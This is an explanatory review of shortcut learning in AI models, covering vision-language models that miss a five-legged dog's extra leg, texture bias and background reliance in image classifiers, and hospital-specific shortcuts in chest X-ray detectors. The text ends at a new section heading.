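# Shortcut learning and ignored evidence in AI models on unexpected inputs

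## What shortcuts and priors are, and why unexpected inputs expose them

AI models that read images or text often fail on an unusual input by giving the answer that would be right for the usual version of it. For example, when shown a picture of a dog with five legs and asked how many legs it has, a model will often answer four. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) added a leg to pictures of dogs, pumas and dozens of other familiar animals. Five leading models of the time almost always reported the normal number of legs, though they made no mistakes on a set of unaltered pictures.

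Newer models still do this. In *BaseRSI*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) showed a picture of a five-legged wolf to four commercial models at various reasoning settings. In 18 of 21 runs, the model answered that the wolf had four legs, and only OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra counted five. An open model, Qwen3.8-27B, described the animal in its written reasoning as "a normal walking dog". Zhang and colleagues chose the wolf from questions that Qwen3.8-27B got wrong and that most attempts to improve it did not fix, so the 18 wrong answers do not show how common the error is. Qwen3.8-27B answered about three quarters of 128 questions from the same test correctly.

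The evidence is the part of the current input that determines the correct answer, here the pixels that show the dog's legs. A prior is what a model expects from its training before it uses the input. Dogs have four legs in nearly all photographs and writing, so a model trained on either will expect four. Prior override is the failure in which a model gives the answer its prior supports even though the evidence contradicts it. *Believing Is Seeing* (Vankadaru and DuTell, 2026) uses the term for images, but it also applies to riddles and documents.

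A shortcut is a decision rule that works on the training data and on similar tests but fails when conditions change. Some shortcuts are based on priors, such as answering "four" whenever the question is how many legs a pictured dog has. Others use no knowledge about the object, such as recognising cows by the grass they stand on.

Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a model was trained on and those it receives later. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) distinguishes two forms. In subpopulation shift, the share of each answer changes, as when a clinic sees more pneumonia than the hospitals that supplied the training scans. In mechanism shift, the inputs for a given answer look different, as when cows appear on a beach.

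### How the models produce an answer

An image classifier computes a long list of numbers from a picture's pixels, uses them to score each label on a fixed list, and outputs the label with the highest score. Nothing in this procedure requires the numbers to describe the object rather than its surroundings.

A large language model (LLM) works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for each token that could come next, picks one, appends it to the text and repeats (Vo, 2026, *From Pixels to Prompts*, an introductory book). Training on text in which dogs have four legs makes "four" a probable next token after a question about a dog's legs, whether or not a picture comes with the question.

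A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text and answers in text. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) lists its usual parts: an encoder that turns the image into lists of numbers, a small adapter that converts these into a form the language model can process alongside words, and the language model, which writes the answer token by token. A VLM can therefore miscount because the encoder loses the fifth leg, or because the language model answers "four" even though the fifth leg is still present in the numbers it received.

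### Shortcuts that an ordinary test cannot catch

The standard account of shortcuts is *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which collected failures that researchers had filed under separate names, among them "dataset bias" and "the Clever Hans effect", and argued that they were one problem. In its toy example, researchers trained a small neural network, a program whose internal numbers are adjusted until its outputs match the training examples, to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers broke the link between position and shape, its performance fell to random guessing, because it had learned where the stars were but nothing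 usable about what they look like.

Geirhos and colleagues sort decision rules into nested sets. The widest set holds every possible rule, most of them useless. For example, "call it a star if any pixel is white" fails because the moons contain white pixels too. The next set holds the rules that give the right answers on the training data. Some of these overfit, meaning that they fit only those examples and fail on new ones. A smaller set holds the rules that also pass an i.i.d. ("independent and identically distributed") test, which uses new examples from the same source. Researchers usually make this test by setting aside a random part of their data. The innermost set holds the intended rule, the one people had in mind when they set the task, which keeps working when conditions change. Shortcuts pass the i.i.d. test but lie outside the innermost set.

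At least three rules correctly classify the stars and moons in pictures from the original source: judging by shape, judging by position, and counting white pixels, since the moons are smaller. All three get the same score on the i.i.d. test, and a bigger test of the same kind would not separate them. More generally, if two rules disagree on one input in a thousand, their accuracies can differ by at most a tenth of a percentage point. To tell them apart, a tester needs inputs on which they disagree, and the original source rarely supplies any. Varying the size of the shapes makes pixel counting fail, and moving them around makes judging by position fail.

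The same arithmetic applies to photographs of dogs. Suppose one in ten thousand shows a dog with five legs and the rest show dogs with four. A rule that ignores the legs and always answers "four" then scores 99.99% on an ordinary collection of these photographs. A rule that counts the legs can score at most 0.01 percentage points higher.

Calling a rule a shortcut assumes that people have decided what the task was, and therefore which rule is the intended one. In The Gradient's essay *Shortcuts*, three of the same researchers point out that shape and position are equally valid solutions under the training set-up, so there is no reason to expect a network to prefer shape, as humans strongly do.

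Geirhos and colleagues describe the same pattern in animals and students. Rats in a maze seemed to distinguish fine differences of colour, although rats have crude colour vision at best. They were smelling the paint, and the apparent ability disappeared once the experimenters controlled for smell. (The paper cites a personal communication from one scientist for this story, so it is better as an illustration than as evidence.) The student example is invented. Alice has spent weeks trying to understand Hannibal's campaigns, while Bob memorised the chapter the night before. The multiple-choice exam asks how many elephants Hannibal had, and Bob gets the better grade. The paper uses such cases to warn that a machine can score well on a dataset without having the ability the dataset was supposed to measure.

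Researchers still have no single formal definition of a shortcut feature, as *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes, and the proposed definitions differ in substance. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) splits the input into a core feature and a spurious one, and requires that, during training, the spurious feature carry information about the answer that the core feature lacks. Under this definition, the star-and-moon network did not take a shortcut, because shape alone determines the answer and position adds no information. The looser 2020 definition includes any rule that passes the i.i.d. test but fails under shift, so it covers that network too.

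### When it is reasonable to rely on a prior

Answering "four" is not foolish in itself. Photographs blur, legs overlap, and a tail or a second dog can pass for a leg. Someone who glimpses five legs on a dog has usually made a mistake. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a belief on new evidence, gives the exact trade-off. In terms of odds it reads:

odds after seeing the picture = prior odds × likelihood ratio

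The likelihood ratio is how many times as probable the visual evidence would be under one answer as under the other. Suppose the prior odds are 10,000 to 1 that a dog has four legs rather than five, and a five-legged dog is 1,000 times as likely as a four-legged one to produce the evidence in the picture. Because the evidence favours five, we divide the prior odds for four by 1,000. That leaves odds of 10 to 1 for four legs, a probability of about 91%. "Four" is still the right answer, even though the picture seems to be strong evidence for five.

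Now suppose the picture is sharp and well lit, and the evidence favors five by 1,000,000 to 1. The odds become 100 to 1 for five, so "four" is an error. The failure at issue is a prior outweighing clear evidence. Vo and colleagues report that people counted the altered animals' legs almost perfectly after seeing the image for two seconds, so the evidence in those images was clear.

A model can also do the multiplication correctly but start from the wrong prior. Odds of 10,000 to 1 against a dog having five legs may suit holiday snapshots, but a model that uses the same odds for a folder of edited pictures, where about half the dogs may have five legs, will make avoidable mistakes. The question itself is a hint that the picture may be unusual, since people seldom ask how many legs an ordinary dog has.

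Real VLMs roughly follow this calculation. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum, with one term for the evidence and one for the prior. Vankadaru and DuTell fitted such a sum to eleven open VLMs. They used images that contradict expectations and blurred them or covered them with noise to varying degrees. In ten of the eleven models, a clearer image and a weaker prior each made the answer that matched the image more likely. The effects were reliable but small. Together they explained 3 to 10% of the variation in held-out cases, so any single answer depends mostly on other factors.

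### Missing abilities and overridden abilities

A model may wrongly answer "four" because training never taught it the intended rule. The star-and-moon network failed for this reason alone, since it had learned no rule other than position. But a model may also be able to count legs and still give the number its prior supports. People often confuse these failures because the wrong answers look identical. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, argue that the remedies differ. A missing ability calls for new training data, different training or a different design, while changing the prompt may be enough if the model has the ability but its prior overrides it.

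Researchers can tell which failure has occurred by looking for the evidence inside the model. Vo and colleagues trained a simple classifier to separate four-legged from five-legged mammals using the output of the image encoder in LLaVA-OneVision-S, a small open VLM. The classifier was right 95.26% of the time, but the complete VLM answered "four" for 99.43% of the five-legged animals. The encoder's output therefore contained information about the extra leg that the VLM's answers did not reflect.

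That doesn't prove the VLM could count, because the added classifier was trained on exactly this distinction and the language model was not. Vo and colleagues also tested whether the VLM could tell four plain rectangles from five, a task where knowledge of animals can't interfere. It was right about two thirds of the time, compared with half for guessing. This model seems to have both a weak ability to count and a strong prior.

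Wang and colleagues tested for the ability more directly by giving the VLM worked examples. Before the question about, say, a three-legged peacock, it received pictures of other animals, some normal and some altered, each with its correct leg count. A few examples are unlikely to teach a model to count, but they can show it that the question is about the visible legs. If the error then goes away, the model could already count. With sixteen examples, the accuracy of the largest model tested, Qwen3-VL 235B, rose by 27.2 percentage points on altered images across five tasks, but by only 2.9 points on ordinary ones. Examples helped less consistently with pictures of 8 to 16 plain shapes, where no animal suggested a number and the counting itself was unreliable. They raised accuracy for some counts and lowered it for others, which supports the assumption that a few examples are unlikely to teach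 counting.

Examples that fail to help are harder to interpret. Vo and colleagues had earlier given two worked examples to o4-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons before it answers, and its accuracy on the altered animals went from 0.18% to 1.84%. But o4-mini sometimes replied that the labels on the examples were wrong, so this result does not show that it cannot count.

Both failures occur in the cases that follow. Classifiers that relied on a hospital's marks on an X-ray instead of the lungs never learned the intended rule, while many errors on altered pictures come from models that can do what the question asks. A single test can also include errors from both prior override and a lack of visual detail, as two pictures from Zhang and colleagues show. Qwen3.8-27B received the five-legged wolf as 84 image tokens, the units into which a VLM divides a picture, and answered four in all ten runs.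 After a modification raised the number of tokens to 2,124, it answered five in every run. The same modification did not help with a picture of a car whose Audi badge had five rings instead of four. It increased the tokens covering the badge from 21 to 84, but the model still answered four each time. In its reasoning, the model named the brand first and then counted up to the expected number. It answered correctly, in six runs out of seven, only after the researchers also added a procedure for counting what is visible instead of assuming the typical number.

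## Image classifiers that rely on background and texture

Much of what researchers know about shortcuts comes from work on image classifiers between 2018 and 2020. Most of these classifiers were convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which pass small pattern detectors over a picture and combine their outputs layer by layer. They were usually trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs labeled with 1,000 categories. The most common network was ResNet-50, a CNN with about 26 million weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

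### Cats with elephant skin

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested whether CNNs mostly recognise surface texture. A common explanation had been that early layers detect edges and later layers assemble these into parts and whole shapes. The researchers used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface pattern of another, to make 1,280 pictures with conflicting cues, such as a cat with elephant skin. They started only from objects and textures that all four of their networks classified correctly. People saw each picture for 300 milliseconds, and both people and networks chose from the same 16 categories.

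When an answer matched either the shape or the texture, it matched the shape 95.9% of the time for people and 22.1% for ResNet-50. The other three networks ranged from 17.2% to 42.9%. These figures exclude answers that matched neither, which were common because style transfer had made many of the pictures hard for both people and networks to recognise.

A classifier can score fairly well on the ordinary ImageNet test by relying on texture. Geirhos and colleagues tested a modified ResNet-50 that could use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels, large enough to show some fur but not a whole cat. It had the right label among its top five guesses for 70.0% of ImageNet pictures, against 92.9% for the normal network. The team then repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the category. On these pictures the patch network scored 10.0%. A normal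 ResNet-50 trained on them went by shape in 81% of pictures that combined one category's shape with another's texture, so the architecture is capable of using shape.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) argue in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* that the conflict pictures were unfair to the networks. The textures contained shape information. The "bottle" texture, for instance, was a picture of many bottles side by side. Style transfer also spread the texture across the background, so the texture took up more of the picture than the object did. People answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape.

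Burgert and colleagues instead removed one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy a classifier kept. When they smoothed away texture but preserved edges, a ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80% of its original accuracy. When they cut the picture into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys the overall outline, it kept 83%. With a 6 by 6 grid, which also breaks up the contours of parts, it kept 28%, while people kept 76%. This network depended mainly on local shape and much less on texture.

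The two experiments measure different things, since a network can follow texture when it conflicts with shape and still recognise objects without texture when nothing contradicts the shape. The 2018 result therefore holds for images with conflicting cues, but it is weak evidence about how CNNs recognise ordinary photographs.

### Birds on the wrong background

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built a dataset called Waterbirds to control the shortcut exactly. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto water backgrounds (ocean or lake) or land backgrounds (forest). The classifier has to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and mallards, from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of each kind of bird has the matching background. There are 3,498 landbirds on land and 184 on water, and 1,057 waterbirds on water and 56 on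 land. In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds.

Sagawa and colleagues report accuracy separately for the four combinations of bird and background. The lowest is the worst-group accuracy. A ResNet-50 with standard training scored 97.3% on average and 60.0% on its worst group. The team weighted the average to match the training mix, in which mismatched pictures make up 5%, so a classifier could get every mismatched picture wrong and still average 95%.

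The same network had classified every training picture correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land. It had fitted those pictures without learning enough from them to recognise new ones. A network that the team stopped after a single pass through the training set looked quite different, with 93.8% on average and 6.7% on its worst group. That is almost what a classifier would score if it looked only at the background. (Part of the 6.7% may have another cause: 77% of the training birds are landbirds, so an undertrained network also has reason to answer "landbird" whatever it sees.)

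### How an easy cue holds back a harder one

A rule that uses only the background scores 95% on the Waterbirds training set, 50% on a balanced test set and 0% on pictures where bird and background conflict. A rule based on the bird itself could score close to 100% on all three. Since that rule would also improve the training score, it isn't obvious why models should fail to learn it.

Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, trace the problem to the loss, the formula that measures how wrong each answer is during training. For two categories the standard choice is the logistic loss, log(1 + e^−m), where the margin m is the classifier's score in favour of the correct label. A negative margin means a wrong answer. Training changes each weight in proportion to the slope of the loss, so the strength with which a picture pulls on the weights depends on the margin:

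pull = 1 / (1 + e^m)

Suppose a classifier trains on 100 bird pictures, 95 with matching backgrounds and 5 without. At the start every margin is about 0, so each picture's influence on training is scaled by a factor of 0.5, and the factors add up to 50. Once the classifier has learned to use the background with a margin of 4, the factor for each of the 95 matching pictures is only 0.018, or 1.7 for all of them together. These pictures show the birds' shapes as clearly as before, but the classifier now learns little about shape from them.

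The 5 mismatched pictures have a margin of −4 and pull with a factor of 0.982 each, or 4.9 together. The total has dropped from 50 to 6.6, and three quarters of it now comes from these five pictures. (A margin of 4 is slightly high. If the background is right 95% of the time, a background-only rule has its lowest loss at a margin of about 2.9, where a matching picture pulls with a factor of 0.05.) A large network can fit the five pictures by memorising some detail of each, such as a particular branch, and then their pull fades too. This would explain why the network classified all 56 waterbirds on land in its training set correctly but still did badly on new ones.

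When every background in the training data matches its label, a classifier can label every training picture correctly from the background alone. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, made versions of Waterbirds with different shares of matching backgrounds. Worst-group accuracy was 91.9% when half the backgrounds matched, 73.8% when 95% did and 38.4% when all did.

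*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for the way frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. (The gradient is the set of slopes that training follows.) Pezeshki and colleagues proved a version of this effect. In a simplified, very wide network with two categories and two linked features, strengthening the stronger feature lowers the trained network's response to the weaker one. Their remedy, spectral decoupling, adds a penalty for large output scores. This keeps margins small, so pictures that the classifier already gets right keep some of their influence on training.

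The team tested the method on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, where the task was to tell blond hair from dark hair. Fewer than 1% of the training pictures show blond men. Accuracy on blond men rose from 40.35% to 83.24%, while average accuracy fell from 94.61% to 91.64%. The method can be used without identifying gender as the shortcut, though for this task the team used a variant with four settings to tune.

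Starvation depends on the easy cue being learned first. In *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model*, Li (2026) analysed a classifier whose input consists of two equally easy cues, an intended one and a shortcut. If the intended cue is always right, training gives the shortcut some weight, but less than the intended cue, and the classifier makes no errors. It switches to the shortcut only if the intended cue is noisy and the shortcut is more reliable in training. Even then, whether the switch does harm depends on the test data. In one of Li's settings, the intended cue is right 77.5% of the time and the shortcut 90%. A classifier that follows the shortcut errs 65% of the time if the shortcut's accuracy drops to 35% in testing, but it still beats the intended rule if the shortcut's accuracy is 85%.

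Pezeshki and colleagues tested a set of coloured digits that meets Li's condition for a switch. The classifier has to separate the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, but a quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so shape can predict the label at most 75% of the time. Colour agrees with the label in 80 to 90% of the training pictures but in only 10% of the test pictures. A classifier trained in the standard way scored 23.7% on the test. In Waterbirds, by contrast, the bird is the better cue, but networks take longer to learn it than to learn water and forest.

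### Why the simplest cue tends to win

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, studied which cue a network learns when any of several would be sufficient. In their artificial data, they measured a cue's simplicity by the number of straight pieces in the boundary that separates the two categories. One piece is enough if all positive examples lie to the right of zero and all negative ones to the left, while four are needed if the categories alternate in five bands.

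Another version of the experiment used real images, with a handwritten digit placed above a small photograph. A zero always came with a car and a one with a truck, so either half gave the answer. Four well-known CNNs reached 100% accuracy by relying on the digit alone. Their accuracy did not change when the vehicles were replaced at random, but it fell to chance when the digits were. GoogLeNet, one of the four, scored 95.4% when its only task was to tell cars from trucks, so the vehicles were not too hard for the networks to classify.

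In another experiment by Shah and colleagues, the simple cue gave the right answer 95% of the time, while each of several complex cues gave it every time. Small, fully connected networks still used only the simple cue and scored about 95% on new data. When the researchers removed that cue, the same networks learned the complex ones and scored 100%. So a shortcut can reduce accuracy even on test data from the same source as the training data. Neither averaging several networks nor training on deliberately perturbed inputs solved the problem.

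These results all come from data designed to have one very simple cue. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that earlier demonstrations used such semi-synthetic datasets because "feature" had no general and rigorous definition. They provide one and show that simplicity bias occurs in networks with a single hidden layer, which are far shallower than ResNet-50. Natural photographs rarely contain a cue as simple as a printed zero, so the bias is probably less extreme there.

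### Equal scores, different rules

Sometimes the training data does not favour either rule, and which one a model learns depends on chance in training. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The copies differed only in the random seed, which sets arbitrary choices in training such as the starting weights. Their accuracy was nearly identical on the ordinary test, with a mean of 75.9% and a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the test pictures, the mean was 19.7% and the standard deviation 2.4 points. A copy's score on the ordinary test was a poor predictor of its score on the altered pictures.

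D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many classifiers that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. On average, two copies of a classifier gave different labels to 16% of the ordinary test pictures and 51% of the pictures in ObjectNet, a set that shows familiar objects in varied settings and positions.

They distinguish this from structural failures, in which a model must use the shortcut to get the best possible score on the original source. Their example is a skin-cancer classifier that used the ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks may reflect information that the photograph lacks, so a classifier that ignored them would score worse on the original data, and retraining with a new seed won't help. The coloured digits are also a structural failure. Waterbirds with 100% matching backgrounds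 is underspecified, because the bird and the background predict the label equally well. The standard version, with 95% matching backgrounds, is neither, because the bird predicts the label better than the background does, yet trained classifiers still rely on the background.

### Giving rare groups more weight

Researchers can increase the influence of mismatched pictures if it is too small. Sagawa and colleagues sampled the four groups equally often, which raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 63.7% to 88.0%. (The baseline is higher than the earlier 60.0% because they searched more settings here.) They also used group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), which shifts weight during training towards the groups with the highest loss, and reached 91.4%.

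Group DRO worked well only when the network was kept from fitting the training set perfectly. A network that already classifies every training picture correctly has almost no loss left in any group, so group DRO can change little. Sagawa and colleagues therefore either penalised large weights or stopped training early. With a strong penalty, group DRO scored 84.6% on the worst group. Standard training with the same penalty scored 21.3%, since a network that cannot fit every picture misclassifies the rare ones first.

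*Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) compared specialised methods with simply reweighting the data or discarding pictures until the groups were the same size. The simple methods did about as well as the best specialised ones. On Waterbirds, discarding pictures gave 89.1% accuracy on the worst group, although it left at most 224 of the 4,795 training pictures.

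All these methods require someone to have noticed the shortcut and recorded which pictures contain it. Idrissi and colleagues found that these records matter more for choosing among trained models than for training them. Reweighting can also reduce accuracy. Sagawa and colleagues found that equal sampling lowered worst-group accuracy from 66.4% to 64.8% on a task about whether one sentence contradicts another, where words like "never" are the shortcut. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports that some groups can fare worse even with balanced data and no obvious shortcut, because other groups are simpler for the model.

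### Networks that encode the bird without using it

Kirichenko and colleagues found that a network trained on Waterbirds learns a lot about birds, although the starvation argument suggests it should learn little. They took the network that scored 73.8% on its worst group and tested it on the same kinds of birds against plain grey backgrounds. Its worst-group accuracy was 93.7% without any further training. Even for the network that had never seen a mismatched picture, accuracy rose from 38.4% to 94%.

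The last layer of a classifier adds up the features that the earlier layers compute, each multiplied by a weight. Kirichenko and colleagues concluded that the earlier layers represented both bird and background, and that the last layer gave the background too much weight. So they kept the earlier layers unchanged and trained a new last layer on a small set with groups of equal size. The table shows their result next to those of Sagawa and colleagues. The baselines differ because the teams trained their networks differently, so comparisons are fair only within each team's rows.

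| Training on Waterbirds | Source | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Sagawa and colleagues | 97.0% | 63.7% |
| Equal sampling of groups | Sagawa and colleagues | 95.1% | 88.0% |
| Group DRO | Sagawa and colleagues | 93.5% | 91.4% |
| Standard | Kirichenko and colleagues | 98.1% | 74.9% |
| Standard, then a new last layer | Kirichenko and colleagues | 94.2% | 92.9% |

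This resembles the small VLM whose image encoder registered a fifth leg that its answers left out. But the Waterbirds networks started with weights pretrained on ImageNet, which contains many birds, so some of their bird features came from there.

To check this, Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks from scratch on pictures like those of Shah and colleagues, which combined a digit (the shortcut) with a second image (the intended cue). When the digit matched the label in 95% or 99% of training pictures, a simple classifier using the network's last features could identify the intended cue almost as accurately as a network trained on that cue alone. When the digit always matched, the networks had 0% accuracy on their worst group. The classifier could still identify the intended cue in that case if it was another digit or a piece of clothing, but did much less well if it was a car or truck.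 So a few conflicting examples seem to be enough for a network to encode the harder cue, but not to rely on it.

*On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) extended the comparison to several image and language tasks. Standard training produced features nearly as useful as those from methods designed to resist shortcuts, and the choice of architecture and pretraining strongly affected feature quality.

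Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested last-layer retraining on medical data and found that it can improve results for the worst group but remains susceptible to shortcuts. The method also reduces reliance on texture less than reliance on backgrounds. When Kirichenko and colleagues retrained only the last layer of an ImageNet network on the repainted pictures, the share of conflict pictures that it classified by shape rose from 21.4% to 34.0%. Training the whole network on those pictures gave 81.4%, so much of the reliance on texture must come from the earlier layers.

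### Newer networks, architectures and learning rates

Pretraining on more data makes classifiers more accurate on altered pictures, but accuracy still varies by chance between copies of the same model. D'Amour and colleagues also tested a larger CNN pretrained on 300 million images. On pictures with greatly reduced contrast, its accuracy averaged 46.2%, compared with 9.1% for ResNet-50. Across 30 copies that shared this pretraining and differed only in the final stage of training, the standard deviation was 1.9 points on those pictures and 0.1 on the ordinary test.

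The 2025 experiments of Burgert and colleagues cover more recent designs, including vision transformers (ViTs), which divide a picture into patches and let every patch exchange information with every other. In the most telling condition, the 6 by 6 shuffle, ResNet-50 kept 28% of its accuracy with basic training but 62% with a modern training recipe, about as much as a standard ViT (64%). Two compact CNNs, EfficientNet and MobileNetV3, kept less than 25%. People kept 76%, as did the ViT from CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. How a network was trained mattered at least as much as whether it was a CNN or a transformer.

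Some of the gain may be superficial because, as Burgert and colleagues acknowledge, modern training recipes often blank out parts of pictures, which prepares networks for a test with shuffled pieces. Their test also doesn't show whether CLIP would ignore a misleading background, since every cue they left in the picture pointed to the right answer. The largest network they tested had 88 million weights, which is small by current standards.

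Suhail, Goel and Sethi (2026), in *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers (Student Abstract)*, planted shortcuts in the training pictures and then tested models with and without them. Vision transformers ignored the real content of the pictures almost entirely, especially when they lacked the signals that mark each patch's position. CNNs resisted the shortcuts somewhat better, particularly at low learning rates, where each training step changes the weights only a little. A 2025 paper, *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, reached the opposite conclusion about learning rates. The study by Suhail and colleagues is small and uses artificial shortcuts, so it is a poor basis for choosing either a learning rate or an architecture.

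## Chest X-rays and medical exam questions

In 2020, several research groups trained neural networks to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays and reported very high accuracy. Their positive scans came from one source and their negative scans from another, so the data resembled the version of Waterbirds where every background matches the bird. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee built a similar dataset to find out what such networks learn.

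The 112,120 negative scans came from the hospital of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), and the 408 positive scans came from a public collection of figures from scientific papers and images from websites. Anything that differed between the two sources, such as cropping or lettering, predicted the diagnosis perfectly. The team trained DenseNet-121, a CNN that some published COVID-19 detectors had also used.

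DeGrave and colleagues measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a network gives a randomly chosen positive scan a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC was 0.992 on new scans from the same two sources but 0.76 on scans from the Valencia region of Spain, so the networks lost about half of their advantage over guessing.

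Training on the Spanish scans and testing on the others gave no better results. The AUC fell from 0.995 on new Spanish scans to 0.70 on the NIH and web images. The researchers had expected fewer shortcuts in data from a single region, but the positive and negative scans still came from separate collections.

The drop might have occurred because the Spanish scans were harder to classify. Scientific papers tend to print clear cases, while the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, and a patient can test positive without visible signs in the lungs. DeGrave and colleagues therefore relabeled the Spanish scans, counting one as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. The drop remained, and using simpler networks didn't reduce it.

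### Side markers, shoulders and image edges

To see what the networks relied on, the team made saliency maps, which estimate how much each pixel contributes to a network's output. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs. They also highlighted arrows drawn on the scan, the edges of the image, the diaphragm, and the markers that label the patient's left or right side. The style of these markers differed between the two sources.

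Saliency maps are only estimates, so DeGrave and colleagues also edited the scans. When they swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative scan, the network's estimated probability that the negative scan showed COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about one in two. The positive scan's score fell, but the network still classified it as positive. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect. Moving the shoulders in another negative scan up to the top corners, where they usually appeared in the positive scans, also raised its score.

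The lungs did contain usable evidence. The team trained another type of network to alter negative scans so they looked positive, and vice versa. The network changed the cloudiness of the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but it also added or removed side markers and altered the image borders. A COVID-19 detector trained on these scans could learn from all of these differences, and nothing in the training data would make it rely on the lungs rather than the markers or borders.

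### Recognising the hospital

Researchers had already seen shortcut learning in pneumonia detection. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from NIH, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. According to the labels, 34.2% of the Mount Sinai scans showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of the scans from the other two sources.

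A network trained to detect pneumonia on scans from NIH and Mount Sinai had an AUC of 0.931 on new scans from both hospitals together, but 0.815 on scans from Indiana. Its AUC was also lower when each of the original hospitals was tested separately, at 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for NIH. The combined figure is higher because most pneumonia scans came from Mount Sinai and most of the others from NIH, so a network that recognises the hospital can correctly rank most pairs of scans with and without pneumonia. Zech and colleagues calculated that sorting the scans by hospital alone gives an AUC of 0.861.

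A second network, trained to identify which hospital a scan came from, was correct for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai scans. Covering the side markers would not have prevented this, because many other parts of the image also revealed the hospital. When the team divided NIH scans into 49 regions, an average of about 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

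Zech and colleagues tested whether unequal disease rates cause networks to use the hospital as a shortcut. They assembled five sets of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from NIH. Pneumonia affected 5% of the patients in every set, and only its split between the hospitals varied. When the rates were equal, the AUC was 0.739 on new scans from the two hospitals and 0.732 on scans from Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on the two hospitals' scans and fell to 0.641 on Indiana's. The rise is strong evidence that the network used the difference in rates. The fall is less certain because the Indiana data contained only 39 cases of pneumonia.

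Building a separate model for each hospital doesn't solve the problem. Within Mount Sinai, a network could distinguish inpatient scans from emergency department scans without error, and pneumonia was more common among inpatients (41.1% against 32.8%). The departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images were stored with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand.

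Even the general look of a scan can serve as a shortcut. Contrast and sharpness depend on the X-ray machine and its software, and removing markers doesn't change them. Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023), in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, trained one network to detect only sharpness and another to detect only contrast. They used 46,894 X-rays without any findings, so neither network could learn from signs of disease. For the first network, they split the X-rays at random, altered the sharpness of one half and trained the network to tell the halves apart. They did the same with contrast for the second.

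The team then applied both networks to collections of COVID-19 scans. On COVIDx, a public dataset for training COVID-19 detectors, the sharpness network separated positive from negative scans with an AUC of 0.84, and the contrast network did so with an AUC of 0.81. Both did little better than guessing on scans from Henry Ford Health, a US hospital group that had collected its positive and negative scans at the same hospitals over the same months.

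Zhang and colleagues also trained an ordinary COVID-19 detector on each dataset. The COVIDx detector had an AUC of 1.00 on its own test set and between 0.57 and 0.61 on three outside datasets. The Henry Ford detector scored 0.78 on its own test set and 0.75 to 0.79 on outside datasets. This comparison supports DeGrave and Janizek's proposal, in Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, that every hospital in a study should contribute both positive and negative scans. It doesn't show how much of the COVIDx detector's drop came from contrast and sharpness, since the sources may have differed in other ways too.

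### Shortcuts that work at every hospital

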